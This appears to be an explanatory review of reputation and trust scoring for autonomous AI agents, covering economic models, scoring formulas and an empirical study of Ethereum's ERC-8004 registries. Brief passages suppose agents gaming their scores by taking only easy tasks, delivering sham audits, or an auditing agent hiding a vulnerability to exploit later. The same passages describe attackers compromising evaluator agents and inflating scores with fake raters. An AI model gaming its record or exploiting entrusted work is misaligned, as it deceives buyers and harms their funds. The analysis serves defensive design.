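# Reputation and trust scores for autonomous AI agents, and the feedback loops they create

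## What is a reputation score for an AI agent, and what is it meant to do?

AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as buying, selling or doing tasks, with little human direction. Some of them now hire and pay other agents. A reputation score is a number that summarises an agent's past behaviour, as others have reported or recorded it. Buyers use it to predict how an unfamiliar agent will behave, which helps them choose whom to hire or buy from. Online marketplaces have given human sellers such scores since the 1990s, but scores for agents are much newer. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, described a marketplace unveiled by a cryptocurrency exchange in June 2026, where software settles small payments and builds lasting reputations without human involvement.

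*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes an agent that has to hire another agent to look for security holes in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money automatically. The contract belongs to a financial service with $10 million in assets. Agent α has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, and automated tests checked the results. Agent β has done only 50 debugging jobs, at 88%, but it has also done 30 security audits, at 85%, and human experts reviewed those. A single score built from job counts and success rates would probably put α first because it leads on both, but none of α's 500 jobs was an audit. *AgentReputation* favors β, which seems right, though 30 audits are a small sample, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to the low 90s.

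Each candidate has an operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and profits from it. A rater is the source of a rating, and can be a person, another agent or an automated check such as α's test suite.

Trust is one party's willingness to rely on another, and a reputation score is only one input to it. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, distinguishes two meanings of trust. The first is an estimate of reliability, the probability that the other party will do what one depends on it to do. The second is the decision to depend on it, which also takes into account the stakes and the alternatives. A person who refuses to climb down an old, worn rope from a third-floor window in a fire drill will use it in a real fire, without believing it is any stronger. Private knowledge can also outweigh the public record, so one can say "I trust you despite your bad reputation"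 without contradiction. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply this distinction to AI agents. They treat reputation as the public, checkable history and trust as a private threshold that each buyer sets for the job. A buyer might accept an agent with a 92% record for fixing a web page but not for a $10 million contract.

A buyer also needs to establish an agent's identity and authorisation, which no reputation score establishes. Identity means who the agent is and who deployed it, and authorisation means what it may do, such as how much of its user's money it may spend. *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), a World Economic Forum article by the head of an industry alliance for login standards, says that any agent that shops must have both, along with a way to trace each action to a person who can withdraw the authority. The article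 does not include past performance among these requirements, and an agent could meet all of them and still do poor work.

Validation, by contrast, checks whether a particular piece of work is right. Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, a blockchain standard that defines public registries for agents, includes a separate registry for validation, where independent checkers can re-run a job or supply a cryptographic proof about it. The better the validation, the less a buyer needs reputation. If the buyer can easily check a result before paying, as with a mathematical proof in machine-readable form, the agent doesn't need a track record. Scores are more useful for work like the audit, where a missed hole may stay hidden for months after payment.

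### Hidden quality and hidden effort

A score addresses two problems, and they call for different things from it.

The first is hidden quality, which economists call adverse selection. Agents differ in ability, and their operators know more about it than buyers do. Buyers who can't tell agents apart will pay only what an average agent is worth. Operators of good agents that are costly to run then withdraw, which lowers the average, and buyers offer even less. A track record helps by giving buyers evidence of an agent's quality. Suppose half the agents on a market complete 90% of their jobs and the other half complete 50%. A buyer who picks at random has a 50% chance of getting the better kind. If the buyer picks an agent with five successes and no failures, the chance is about 95%.

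The second problem is hidden effort, or moral hazard. Agent β may be able to do a careful audit but still deliver a hasty one, because a careful audit uses more computing, which the operator pays for. Evidence of ability does not help much with this. The record helps because the operator could lose its good standing if β does poor work.

Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* makes the same distinction between a seller who would deliver good work even if nobody punished bad work and a seller who delivers it to protect future sales. A single published score usually has to cover both reasons for good work, though one can change without the other. If an operator plans to shut an agent down next week, the agent's score may still accurately indicate what it can do, but the operator no longer has any reason to pay for effort. The operator is ordinarily the party that weighs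 future income, and it picks the model, the computing budget and the instructions, whether or not the AI system has anything like a concern for its score.

### When reputation keeps a seller honest

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler gave the classic account of hidden effort in 1981, and Rasmusen restates it as a game. In each period, a seller delivers either high quality, which costs something to produce, or low quality, which costs nothing. Buyers pay before they know which they are getting. At the end of the period they all find out, and they never again buy from a seller who delivered low quality.

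Write *g* for the one-off gain from cheating, *m* for the premium (the profit an honest seller makes each period), and *d* for the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit next period. A seller who cheats gains *g* now and loses *m* in every later period. Those lost profits are worth *m* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), which adds up to *m* × *d*/(1 − *d*). So honesty pays if

*m* × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *g*

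Suppose a careful audit costs the operator 10 in computing, a sham audit costs nothing, and the price is 11. Then the gain from cheating is *g* = 10 and the profit from a careful audit is *m* = 1, so *d*/(1 − *d*) must be at least 10, and *d* must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. This means the operator must discount the future at an interest rate of no more than 10% per period. The factor *d* can also stand for the chance that there is a next period. In that case, the operator must expect at least ten more periods of business, because each is worth 1 and cheating is worth 10.

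If competition pushed the price down to 10, the premium *m* would be zero and no amount of patience would make honesty profitable. In Rasmusen's version, buyers prevent this because they read a price cut as a sign of low quality and stay away. Software that simply took the cheapest offer above some score would reward price cuts, which would shrink the premium and weaken the incentive for honest work.

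The condition also rests on strong assumptions. One is that buyers see the cheating. If only half of all cheats are detected, the expected loss halves, and *d* has to reach 20/21, about 0.95. If a seller can cheat for five periods before anyone notices, it will stay honest only if *d* is at least 0.98. Another assumption is that the seller cannot start afresh. With the numbers above, an operator that could open a new account and earn the full premium again after missing ten periods or fewer would lose less than 10 by cheating, however patient it was. The game must also have no last period that everyone can foresee, because a seller has no reason to be honest in the last period, hence none in the one before, and so on back to the start. Even where all of this holds, honesty isn't guaranteed. Rasmusen points out that low quality remains a possible equilibrium, because nobody pays for quality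 that nobody expects.

In the simple game, *g* is a fixed number. In *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), it grows with the score. The paper is a theoretical study of agents whose operators can abandon one identity for another. It treats reputation as capital with two parts, the level of the score and its maturity, meaning how much evidence is behind it. Both bring in business, and a high score brings in more when a long record backs it. The agent earns a fee on the money it handles, but its operator could also steal a share of that money and leave. A better reputation therefore increases both what the operator would lose by cheating and what it could steal.

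In the simple condition, the two effects cancel as long as the volume of business is steady. With a 5% fee and all of the money open to theft, *g* is 95% of each period's volume and *m* is 5%, so honesty requires *d* ≥ 0.95 whether the volume is a hundred dollars or a million. The effects stop cancelling when one job is far larger than the agent's usual work, because that raises *g* without raising *m*. The $10 million contract may well be such a job, if an auditor that found a vulnerability could keep quiet about it and exploit it later.

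### The loop from score to work and back

Buyers consult an agent's reputation score as a measurement, and the score also determines which agents get work. The next example follows agent α through one turn of this feedback loop.

1. α fixes a bug (behaviour).
2. A test suite runs on the result and records a pass (rating).
3. The marketplace combines that pass with the results of α's earlier jobs into one figure, by whatever formula it uses (aggregation).
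4. A buyer searches for an agent, and α comes out near the top (selection). *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), which sets out a design based on the Agentverse platform, has a search of this sort, with agents ranked by how well they match the task and by reputation, price and availability.
5. α gets the next job and does it, well or badly, and that job supplies the data for the next score (new behaviour and new data).

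Agent β, further down the list, gets no job in this turn and so adds nothing to its record. The data behind each new score come from the agents that the previous score selected. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, which is an extreme case, an agent with no record would get no work and never build one, so each newcomer has to start with a small amount of maturity.

The loop can go wrong at four places. Raters may report inaccurately, out of kindness, fear, carelessness or a private arrangement with the agent. The aggregation may count ratings it should not, such as ratings for debugging when the agent is being considered for an audit, or praise from fifty accounts that one operator controls. Selection may keep sending work to agents that did well early, so better agents never get the chance to prove themselves. And operators who know what goes into the score may try to raise it without improving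 the service; Tomašev and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes only simple, low-risk tasks.

### What differs from human sellers

Markets for human sellers have all four weaknesses. Agents add other difficulties, starting with how easily they can get an identity. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a design in which an agent creates its own identifier at startup and can trade at once, and only its reputation limits how far others rely on it. Gatta and his co-authors distinguish a protocol identity, which is a lasting account, from an economic identity, which is a person or firm that others can hold responsible. The Ethereum standard provides only a protocol identity.

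An operator can also copy an agent, or change the model that runs it while keeping the account, whereas a human seller with ten years of good ratings is at least the same person who earned them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Distributional AGI Safety* that agents working together may be copies of a single base model, which they consider an advantage for coordination. This can be a problem for a buyer comparing scores, because several apparently separate sellers may share the same flaw.

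The raters may be agents too. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes a protocol in which two agents agree on terms, a third party holds the payment and the finished work, and a specialised evaluator agent judges whether the work meets the terms. Its verdict determines whether the payment is released or returned. This lets agents trade work that no simple test can check, but an attacker who gains control of the evaluator can misdirect the payment and distort any score based on the verdict.

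Last, agents act fast. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect them to make thousands of decisions in an instant, too quickly for people to supervise. They compare the danger with the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have set off. Speed can make reputation either more or less effective. If a period in the honesty condition is a job that takes one minute, the next period's profit is worth almost exactly as much as this one's, so impatience hardly matters. But an operator can also do many bad jobs before a person notices the first.

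## How is a score computed from past behaviour?

The simplest score is an agent's average success rate, *r*/(*r* + *s*) for *r* successes and *s* failures. An agent with 95 successes in 100 jobs scores 0.95, but an agent with 2 successes in 2 jobs scores 1.00 and ranks higher. Two jobs are very weak evidence, since an agent that fails half the time has a one in four chance of succeeding at its first two. Wang, Hang and Singh (2014) also point out in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* that the average is 0.5 for both 1 success in 2 jobs and 100 successes in 200.

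The auction site eBay used a sum instead. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) describes a version in which each trade earned +1, 0 or −1, and the score was the total over six months. A sum reflects experience, but it mostly rewards volume. A seller with 500 good trades and 50 bad ones scores 450 and outranks a seller with 400 good trades and no bad ones.

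### The Beta score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a small change to the average:

score = (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2)

One way to compute a score is to treat the agent's true success rate as unknown and, before any job, regard every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each outcome then makes some rates more plausible and others less. The result is a Beta distribution, and the score is its mean. In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An agent with no jobs gets 0.5. Two successes in two jobs give 3/4, or 0.75, and 95 in 100 give 96/102, or 0.94, so the longer record scores higher even though its raw success rate is lower.

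The counts need not be whole numbers. A partly satisfied rater can add 0.5 to each count. Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving ratings from high-value transactions more weight, so that many low-value jobs cannot outweigh a large one.

The Beta score still doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. An agent with 150 successes in 200 jobs also gets 0.75, the same as the agent with 2 successes in 2 jobs. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) therefore adds a second number, confidence, which is the share of the Beta curve that lies within a chosen margin of the mean. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is about 34% for 2 out of 2 and over 99% for 150 out of 200. Wang and colleagues instead measure certainty by how far the curve departs from the flat curve. Their measure rises with the number of jobs and, for a given number of jobs, falls as the outcomes become more mixed.

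### Forgetting and shrinkage

The plain Beta model assumes that an agent's success rate never changes, as ElSalamouny (2009) notes. That is a poor assumption for AI agents, whose operators can replace the underlying model overnight. Jøsang and Ismail deal with this by multiplying the old counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 whenever a new rating arrives.

One example is an agent that gets 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, all 25 bad ratings only bring the score back to 0.5. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score drops below 0.5 after the seventh bad rating. But forgetting also limits the evidence behind a score to about ten jobs' worth, so even a perfect agent can't get above 11/12, or about 0.92. An agent with twenty straight successes already has 0.91, and thousands more would barely raise its score.

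No single factor suits every agent. Wang and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between following recent behaviour and keeping enough evidence. Their method adjusts the factor automatically by checking how well an agent's past record predicted its latest results.

Shrinkage is a further correction for thin evidence. It pulls a score towards a prior, a starting value, and pulls harder the less evidence there is. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, use

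final score = *c* × (Beta score) + (1 − *c*) × 0.5, with *c* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

where *n* is the amount of evidence and *k* sets the strength of the pull. The Beta formula is itself a form of shrinkage, because of its two imaginary jobs, so this shrinks the score twice. With *k* = 3, and before any forgetting, the methods compare as follows.

| Record | Average | Beta score | Beta with shrinkage |
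|---|---|---|---|
| no jobs | undefined | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 150 of 200 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 95 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Shrinkage also slows the feedback from score to work, since one lucky early job raises the score less. Its weak point is the prior, the score assumed for an agent with no record. If the typical agent on a market completes 90% of its jobs, a prior of 0.9 would be more accurate for newcomers than 0.5, but it would also let an operator drop a bad record and start again with a high score.

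### Cairn: a decayed Beta score for AI agents

The shrinkage formula comes from Cairn, a service that Chard and colleagues built so that AI agents could pool their experience of tools, data sources and other agents. An agent looks up a score before using something and submits a rating afterwards, from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). The rater also states how strong its evidence is. Direct use gets full weight, and inspection alone gets half. Evidence loses half its weight every three days.

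One very bad rating lowers an unrated agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. Going without ratings can lower a score much more. An agent with a recent record of 95 successes in 100 would fall from 0.93 to about 0.67 after two weeks without ratings. This decay may suit a web service that can break at any time, but it is a poor fit for slow work. An auditor that finished one job a week and received one full-weight rating for each would never reach a confidence of 0.3, the default minimum for a recommendation in Cairn.

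Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with a slightly stronger pull (*k* = 5) and averaged the results over 100 runs. Some simulated agents were honest, while others gave wrong answers, slandered their peers, colluded, or behaved well for a while and then turned bad. For unreliable agents that rated others truthfully, the final scores were within 0.017 of their true accuracy on average.

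How well the system caught liars depended heavily on how agents used the scores. Chard and colleagues measured this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the system flags most of the liars and few honest agents. When agents picked partners at random, F1 was 1.00. When they picked in proportion to score, it was 0.94. When they refused every partner below a fixed score and confidence, it fell to 0.07, because low-rated agents got no more work and so no more ratings. F1 measures how well the system identifies liars, not how many jobs are spoiled, so this result doesn't show that the strict filter led to more bad work. But a market that used such a filter would have trouble distinguishing liars from untried agents.

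Agents that turned bad were easier to find, and the system flagged 95% of them before the simulation ended. The flagged agents then got little work, their bad ratings faded, other agents tried them again, and the system had to flag them again. Slander did almost no damage while slanderers were a minority, but as they approached half the population, the system came to flag nearly all honest agents.

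For their production case, Chard and colleagues had a language model rate three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. About 73% of the agents averaged above 0.65. Another 10% averaged below 0.35, mostly because their comments were lazy or self-promoting. The ratings had almost no correlation (0.02) with Moltbook's popularity points, and the median agent had 117 points in the low-rated group and 116 in the high-rated group. A second model re-rated 3,306 of the comments, and its ratings correlated at 0.85 with the first model's.

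This is decent evidence that popularity on Moltbook does not measure comment quality, but much weaker evidence that Cairn can pick a good contractor. The agents were writing comments, not doing paid jobs. Agreement between two language models also shows that they apply the rating scale similarly, but both could be making the same mistakes.

### Weighing reports from others

Cairn's formula has no term for a rater's credibility, which helps explain why it depends on an honest majority. Jøsang and Ismail do include one. If a rater has *R* good and *S* bad ratings of its own, its report of *r* successes and *s* failures counts as only

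2*Rr*/((*S* + 2)(*r* + *s* + 2) + 2*R*)

successes, and its reported failures shrink in the same proportion. One report of a success then counts as 0.997 of a success if the rater has 1,000 good ratings and no bad ones. It counts as 0.5 if the rater has three good ratings, 0.29 if it has three good and three bad, and nothing if it has no record. The trouble is that doing good work and giving honest reports are different things. A capable auditor may have every reason to run down its rivals.

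Research on multi-agent systems, in which software agents with different owners deal with one another, has produced several other ways to compute a score. ReGreT, by Sabater and Sierra, starts from an agent's own ratings and gives recent ones more weight. It also calculates how reliable the result is from the number of ratings and how much they vary. For outside reports, the agent uses the social network among agents to choose which witnesses to ask and how much weight to give each one. Huynh and colleagues object that ReGreT does not specify how an agent would learn the structure of that network, which limits the use of witness reports.

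In TRAVOS, an agent weights reports from other agents, called witnesses, by how accurate their past reports were. The agent first computes a Beta score and a confidence from its own dealings, and it asks witnesses only if its confidence is below a set minimum. Suppose a witness reports 18 successes and 2 failures, roughly a 90% success rate. The agent looks up earlier occasions when this witness gave a similar figure and checks how those jobs turned out. The report keeps most of its weight if about nine in ten went well, but loses most of it if only three in ten did.

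Suppose the agent's own record with the seller is one success and one failure. Counting the report at full weight gives a score of 20/24, or 0.83. Counting it at a quarter of its weight gives 6.5/9, or 0.72, and ignoring it gives 0.5.

Teacy and colleagues contrast checking witnesses' past accuracy with methods that discard the reports that differ most from the rest, which work only if most witnesses are honest. Checking past accuracy can work even when most witnesses lie, but it needs repeated dealings with the same witnesses. It would also be vulnerable to a witness that reported accurately on a hundred small jobs and lied about one large one. TRAVOS is also limited to recording each job as a success or a failure.

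FIRE, the model of Huynh and colleagues, relies on a variety of sources. It combines an agent's own experience, reports from witnesses, expectations based on roles (such as belonging to the same organisation), and references that the seller itself collects from past clients and presents. Within each source, FIRE takes an average that favours recent ratings. The overall score is then

(*w*₁*T*₁ + *w*₂*T*₂ + *w*₃*T*₃ + *w*₄*T*₄)/(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄)

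where each *T* is the score from one source and each *w* reflects both how important the asker considers that source and how reliable its data are. Nunes, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Reputation Assessments*, give a simple case with two sources. An asker weights its own experience at 0.75 and witnesses at 0.25. A seller that scores 0.75 on the first and 0.95 on the second gets 0.80 overall.

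The references are FIRE's main novelty. They help a newly arrived agent that knows neither the seller nor any witness. They are also the source most prone to selection bias, because a sensible seller presents its best ones. Mixing sources limits the harm a single liar can do but does not identify the liar. An extended version of FIRE adds a measure of each reporter's credibility.

### EigenTrust

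With TRAVOS, each agent has to learn for itself which witnesses to believe. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina let the whole network do this together. They designed the algorithm in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where some members handed out fake files. They assumed that members who supply good files probably also give honest ratings. The algorithm works in three steps.

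1. Each member *i* subtracts its bad dealings with member *j* from its good ones and replaces any negative result with zero.
2. Member *i* divides these results by their total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. Call the share that goes to *j* *c*(*i*, *j*). A member that trusts nobody gives its whole share to the pre-trusted members, a small group that the network's designers choose in advance.
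3. The algorithm updates every member's global score *t*(*j*), and repeats this step until the scores settle:

new *t*(*j*) = (1 − *a*) × [sum over all *i* of *c*(*i*, *j*) × *t*(*i*)] + *a* × *p*(*j*)

Here *p*(*j*) is 1 divided by the number of pre-trusted members if *j* is one of them, and 0 otherwise. The constant *a* sets how much trust returns to the pre-trusted members in each round. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

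In an example with three agents and *a* = 0.2, A is honest, while B and C have both cheated A and praise only each other. A is the pre-trusted member, and each agent starts with a third of the trust. After one round, A has 0.47 and B and C have 0.27 each. After two rounds, A has 0.57 and B and C have 0.21 each. B and C keep passing their trust back and forth, but they lose a fifth of it every round, so A's share approaches 1.

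If the designers had pre-trusted B instead, the same ratings would leave A with no trust. In a third case, A is pre-trusted again, but B has done enough good work for A that its balance with A is slightly positive. Because no other supplier has a positive balance with A, step 2 sends all of A's trust to B, however small B's balance is.

| Case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pre-trusted | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
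| B pre-trusted | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| A pre-trusted, B has won A over | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

In the last case C has a higher score than A without having done anything honest. A larger network would reduce the effect, because A would have other suppliers to trust, but the weakness is real. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust resists three natural attacks but performs poorly when two kinds of malicious members work together. Kamvar and colleagues describe one such arrangement, in which one group supplies only good files and uses the trust it earns to vouch for a group that supplies fakes.

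In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations of simpler attacks, with 40% of members in a malicious group, about 87% of downloads were fake without the algorithm and about 10% with it. Honest mistakes alone would account for around 5%. These runs assumed that no pre-trusted member belonged to the malicious group. Kamvar and colleagues suggest pre-trusting very few members, such as the network's designers, and leave better ways of choosing them to later work. Choosing them is easier in a network with a recognised founder than in an open market where rival firms run the agents.

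EigenTrust scores are also relative. They add up to 1, so the top member may be excellent or only the least bad. A known cheat can have the same score of zero as a newcomer. To give newcomers a chance, Kamvar and colleagues reserved 10% of selections for members with a score of zero. They made the rest in proportion to trust, because always choosing the most trusted member sent nearly all the downloads to that member.

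### One score for everyone, or one for each asker

EigenTrust and Cairn produce a global score, which is the same for every asker. TRAVOS and FIRE produce a personal score, which depends on the asker's own dealings and on which witnesses it believes. EigenTrust starts with personal scores too. If an agent asks only those it has dealt with, and weights their opinions by its trust in them, the result is its own view. As agents also ask their contacts' contacts, and then the contacts of those agents, all the views converge. One way to keep the views distinct is to make each asker its own pre-trusted member. The first two rows of the table above would then be A's and B's views of the same market. Both would be reasonable, because A wants to avoid B and C, while B and C deal well with each other.

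Askers may also differ in what they want. In an example from Nunes and colleagues, one seller scores 0.80 for quality, 0.59 for timeliness and 0.38 for cost, and another scores 0.53, 0.91 and 0.10. An asker that weights these at 45%, 35% and 20% prefers the first seller, whose weighted total is 0.64 against 0.58 for the second. An asker that put most of the weight on timeliness would prefer the second.

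A global score is easy to look up, and even a new agent can use it to judge others. But it gives attackers a single target, and praise from strangers raises the score that everyone sees. Personal scores, which draw on the asker's own dealings and trusted contacts, are harder for outsiders to inflate, but an asker with neither gets nothing from them. *AgentValve* (2026) replaces the global score with limits on how much money can flow along chains of agents that trust one another.

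### Separate scores for separate topics

Both kinds of score can mislead if they combine different types of work. Agent α, for example, had done 500 debugging jobs but no audits. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that agents could use a single global score to carry a reputation earned in one field into another. They propose a multi-topic version of EigenTrust but have tested it only in simulations of the mechanism.

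The simplest remedy is to count each kind of job separately. For audits alone, the Beta formula gives α a score of 0.5, the same as a newcomer's, and β a score of about 0.83. But this leaves less evidence for each score, and someone has to decide how to divide jobs into kinds.

*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) uses embeddings instead of fixed topics. Each text becomes a list of 384 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each agent's reputation is also a list of this kind, treated as a vector. The vector's direction represents what the agent is good at, and its length represents how much trust the agent has built up. Trust spreads from agent to agent in repeated rounds, much as in EigenTrust. However, in the version that did best on the main test, an agent passes on only the part of its reputation that matches the topic of the job.

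Suppose there are only two topics, debugging and auditing, and one client has a reputation of (0.9, 0.1) while another has (0.2, 0.8). If both hire β for an audit, the first passes on 0.1 to β and the second passes on 0.8, before the usual weighting and damping. A buyer's request is also expressed as a list with one number per topic, and the agents whose reputations most closely match it are ranked first.

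Seliuchenko's test simulated 50 agents in eight fields and ten search requests. On average, 78% of the top five results were agents from the right field. The best configuration reached 98%, but it had more than twice as many jobs whose content was known, and it also counted agents' secondary fields as correct. The amount of such data mattered more than the choice of formula. Seliuchenko also simulated four attacks, including fake accounts and rings of mutual praise. The most damaging attack, in which two medical agents boosted each other, cut the average from 78% to 74%, while one ring raised it to 80%.

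These differences are tiny. The test had ten requests with five results each, so four percentage points is two results out of 50. The test also only checked whether the agent's field matched the request. It shows that TrustFlow can find a medical agent for a medical question, but not whether that agent is competent. TrustFlow has no forgetting factor yet, so an audit from two years ago counts as much as one from yesterday. Seliuchenko lists this as a limitation.

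## What do the reputation systems now running for AI agents contain?

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agent registries, keeps a public record of ratings and leaves readers to turn them into a score, rather than using any of these formulas. Marco De Rossi, Davide Crapis and Jordan Ellis wrote the first draft of the standard in August 2025, and two of its three registries went live in January 2026. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from a company that sells blockchain services, reported in September that the two were running on more than twenty blockchain networks, although the standard was still a draft.

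### How ERC-8004 works

To let other agents find and rate an agent, its operator registers it in the Identity Registry, which issues a numbered token that represents the agent. The token links to a registration file, where the operator describes what the agent does and lists the web addresses at which clients can reach it. The operator can sell the token, and the agent's ratings then pass to the new owner.

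A client hires β and pays it outside the registries, perhaps through x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web services with stablecoins as part of an ordinary web request. Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

Afterwards the client can write a record in the Reputation Registry. The record holds a number, up to two tags that name what the number measures (such as "uptime"), and optionally a link to a file with more detail, such as the task or a receipt. The client can later mark the record as revoked, but this doesn't delete it. Anyone can attach a reply to the record.

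Anyone with a blockchain account can rate β, except β's owner and authorised operators, and raters don't have to show that they hired it. Ethereum's later draft, which preceded the live version, limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required β to sign a permission for each rater. The live version has neither rule. Dropping the permission rule was probably no great loss. The draft acknowledged that an operator could authorise its own fake clients, and an operator could also have withheld permission from a client who seemed likely to complain.

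The registry computes no official score. A reader who wants a score chooses which raters and tags to include, and the registry returns the number of matching records and their mean. Suppose two known clients gave β scores of 80 and 90, and three unknown accounts each gave it 100. A reader who includes only the known clients gets 85, while one who includes everyone gets 94. Singh reports that people discussing the proposal opposed a single official number because it would encourage manipulation and monopoly.

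The third registry, for validation, would let β ask a named checker to examine a particular audit and publish a result from 0 to 100. It is not part of the official deployment, so the official registries currently hold opinions about agents but no independent checks of their work. According to Singh, the developers withdrew the validation registry to rework it with specialists in secure hardware.

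### Most registered agents list no service

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first study of these registries on more than one network. It covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May 2026, along with registration files, transaction fees and x402 payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
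| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

Even the small shares in the second row may be too high, because Xiong and colleagues counted the services that operators had listed in their files. They describe these services as live, but a listed service may not respond.

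Most of the other registrations look like placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but 49,187 agents, nearly all on that network, shared the same one-line description of a trading agent. Bulk registration can be harmless, though. One platform's account on Base received 6,975 agent tokens and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, presumably those of its users.

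On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file, so a client who wanted to hire one could not have learned from the registry how to reach it.

Some ratings also have little to do with any job. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page on a site for browsing the registries, shows the first rating of an Ethereum agent, written the day after launch. The score is 80, and the comment praises the standard without mentioning a task: "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." Another Quicknode page, also titled *Feedback #1* (2026), shows an agent on Base with a score of 100 for "privacy", again with general praise. The file attached to that rating does not match the digital fingerprint stored with it.

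### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues argue that a buyer can rely on a score only if the ratings behind it are comparable, no one can move it at will with a minority of hostile ratings, each rating comes from a real transaction, and manipulation costs more than it can earn. They conclude that the registry meets none of these four conditions.

The ratings are not comparable because raters use the same field for star ratings, percentages, yes-or-no answers, response times and dollars. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures, typically around 1,600. Averaging one of these with a few star ratings gives a meaningless number. Raters also use different scales within the same tag, so averaging only ratings that share a tag may not fix this. Among the 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review", the median was 4 and a quarter were 86 or higher, because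 some raters used a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100.

The same agent can also score quite differently on different networks. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, average scores on the two networks had almost no correlation (0.05). Nearly all of these agents scored 90 to 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but on Base they ranged from 40 to 100. The raters may have been measuring different things, so this doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed about quality. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's identities and ratings across networks. Xiong and colleagues would delay such links until each network's ratings are reliable, because otherwise manipulation on the weakest network would spread to the rest.

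A single rating can move the plain mean to any target, because the registry accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction. For an agent with *n* ratings and a mean of *m*, an attacker who wants a mean of *t* submits

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

If an agent has 100 ratings with a mean of 60, one rating of 3,090 raises the mean to 90. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero.

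This attack works only against readers who accept any number. When Quicknode (2026) computes its own score, it ignores values outside 0 to 100, revoked ratings, and tags that are not on its list. Against such a reader, the attacker in the first example would need 300 ratings of 100 instead of one rating of 3,090. Those 300 ratings would still cost only 81 cents at the fees Xiong and colleagues measured on Base.

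There is also very little evidence that the ratings come from real dealings. On each network, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither a payment receipt nor a reference to a task. Raters may have hired an agent without attaching a receipt, so Xiong and colleagues also looked at payment histories on Base. Only 6.2% of raters there had ever sent a payment of the kind x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. This is good evidence that few ratings followed an x402 payment from the same account, but weaker evidence that the raters had no dealings at all, because a client could pay from one account and rate from another, or pay in some other way.

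A rating can include a payment receipt, but the registry never checks it. Of 669 ratings on Base that gave an x402 payment's identifier, 668 pointed to payments into the same shared account, which holds the money until a job is finished. These identifiers show that somebody paid for something, but not which agent did the work.

Manipulating scores is also cheap. Xiong and colleagues assumed that an agent needs a score of 90 for buyers to trust it. The median agent needed only one rating to reach that score, at a median cost of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. On Base, the median agent with payments the study could trace had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of the attack.

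That ratio exaggerates the danger, because an attacker would not gain all of an agent's income by changing its score, and 70 cents is hardly worth the trouble. The study measured what agents earned, but not whether buyers looked at the ratings before paying. However, the cost of an attack does not rise with the size of the job, so if buyers chose an auditor for a $10 million contract by its unfiltered average score, an attacker could change their choice for a fraction of a cent.

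### Who wrote the ratings

Xiong and colleagues also looked for Sybil identities, which are multiple accounts that one party secretly controls. A new blockchain account needs some of the network's currency to pay transaction fees, and usually another account has to send it. They traced each rater to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged raters with a common source as coordinated, even when the raters were on different networks.

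| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged raters | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
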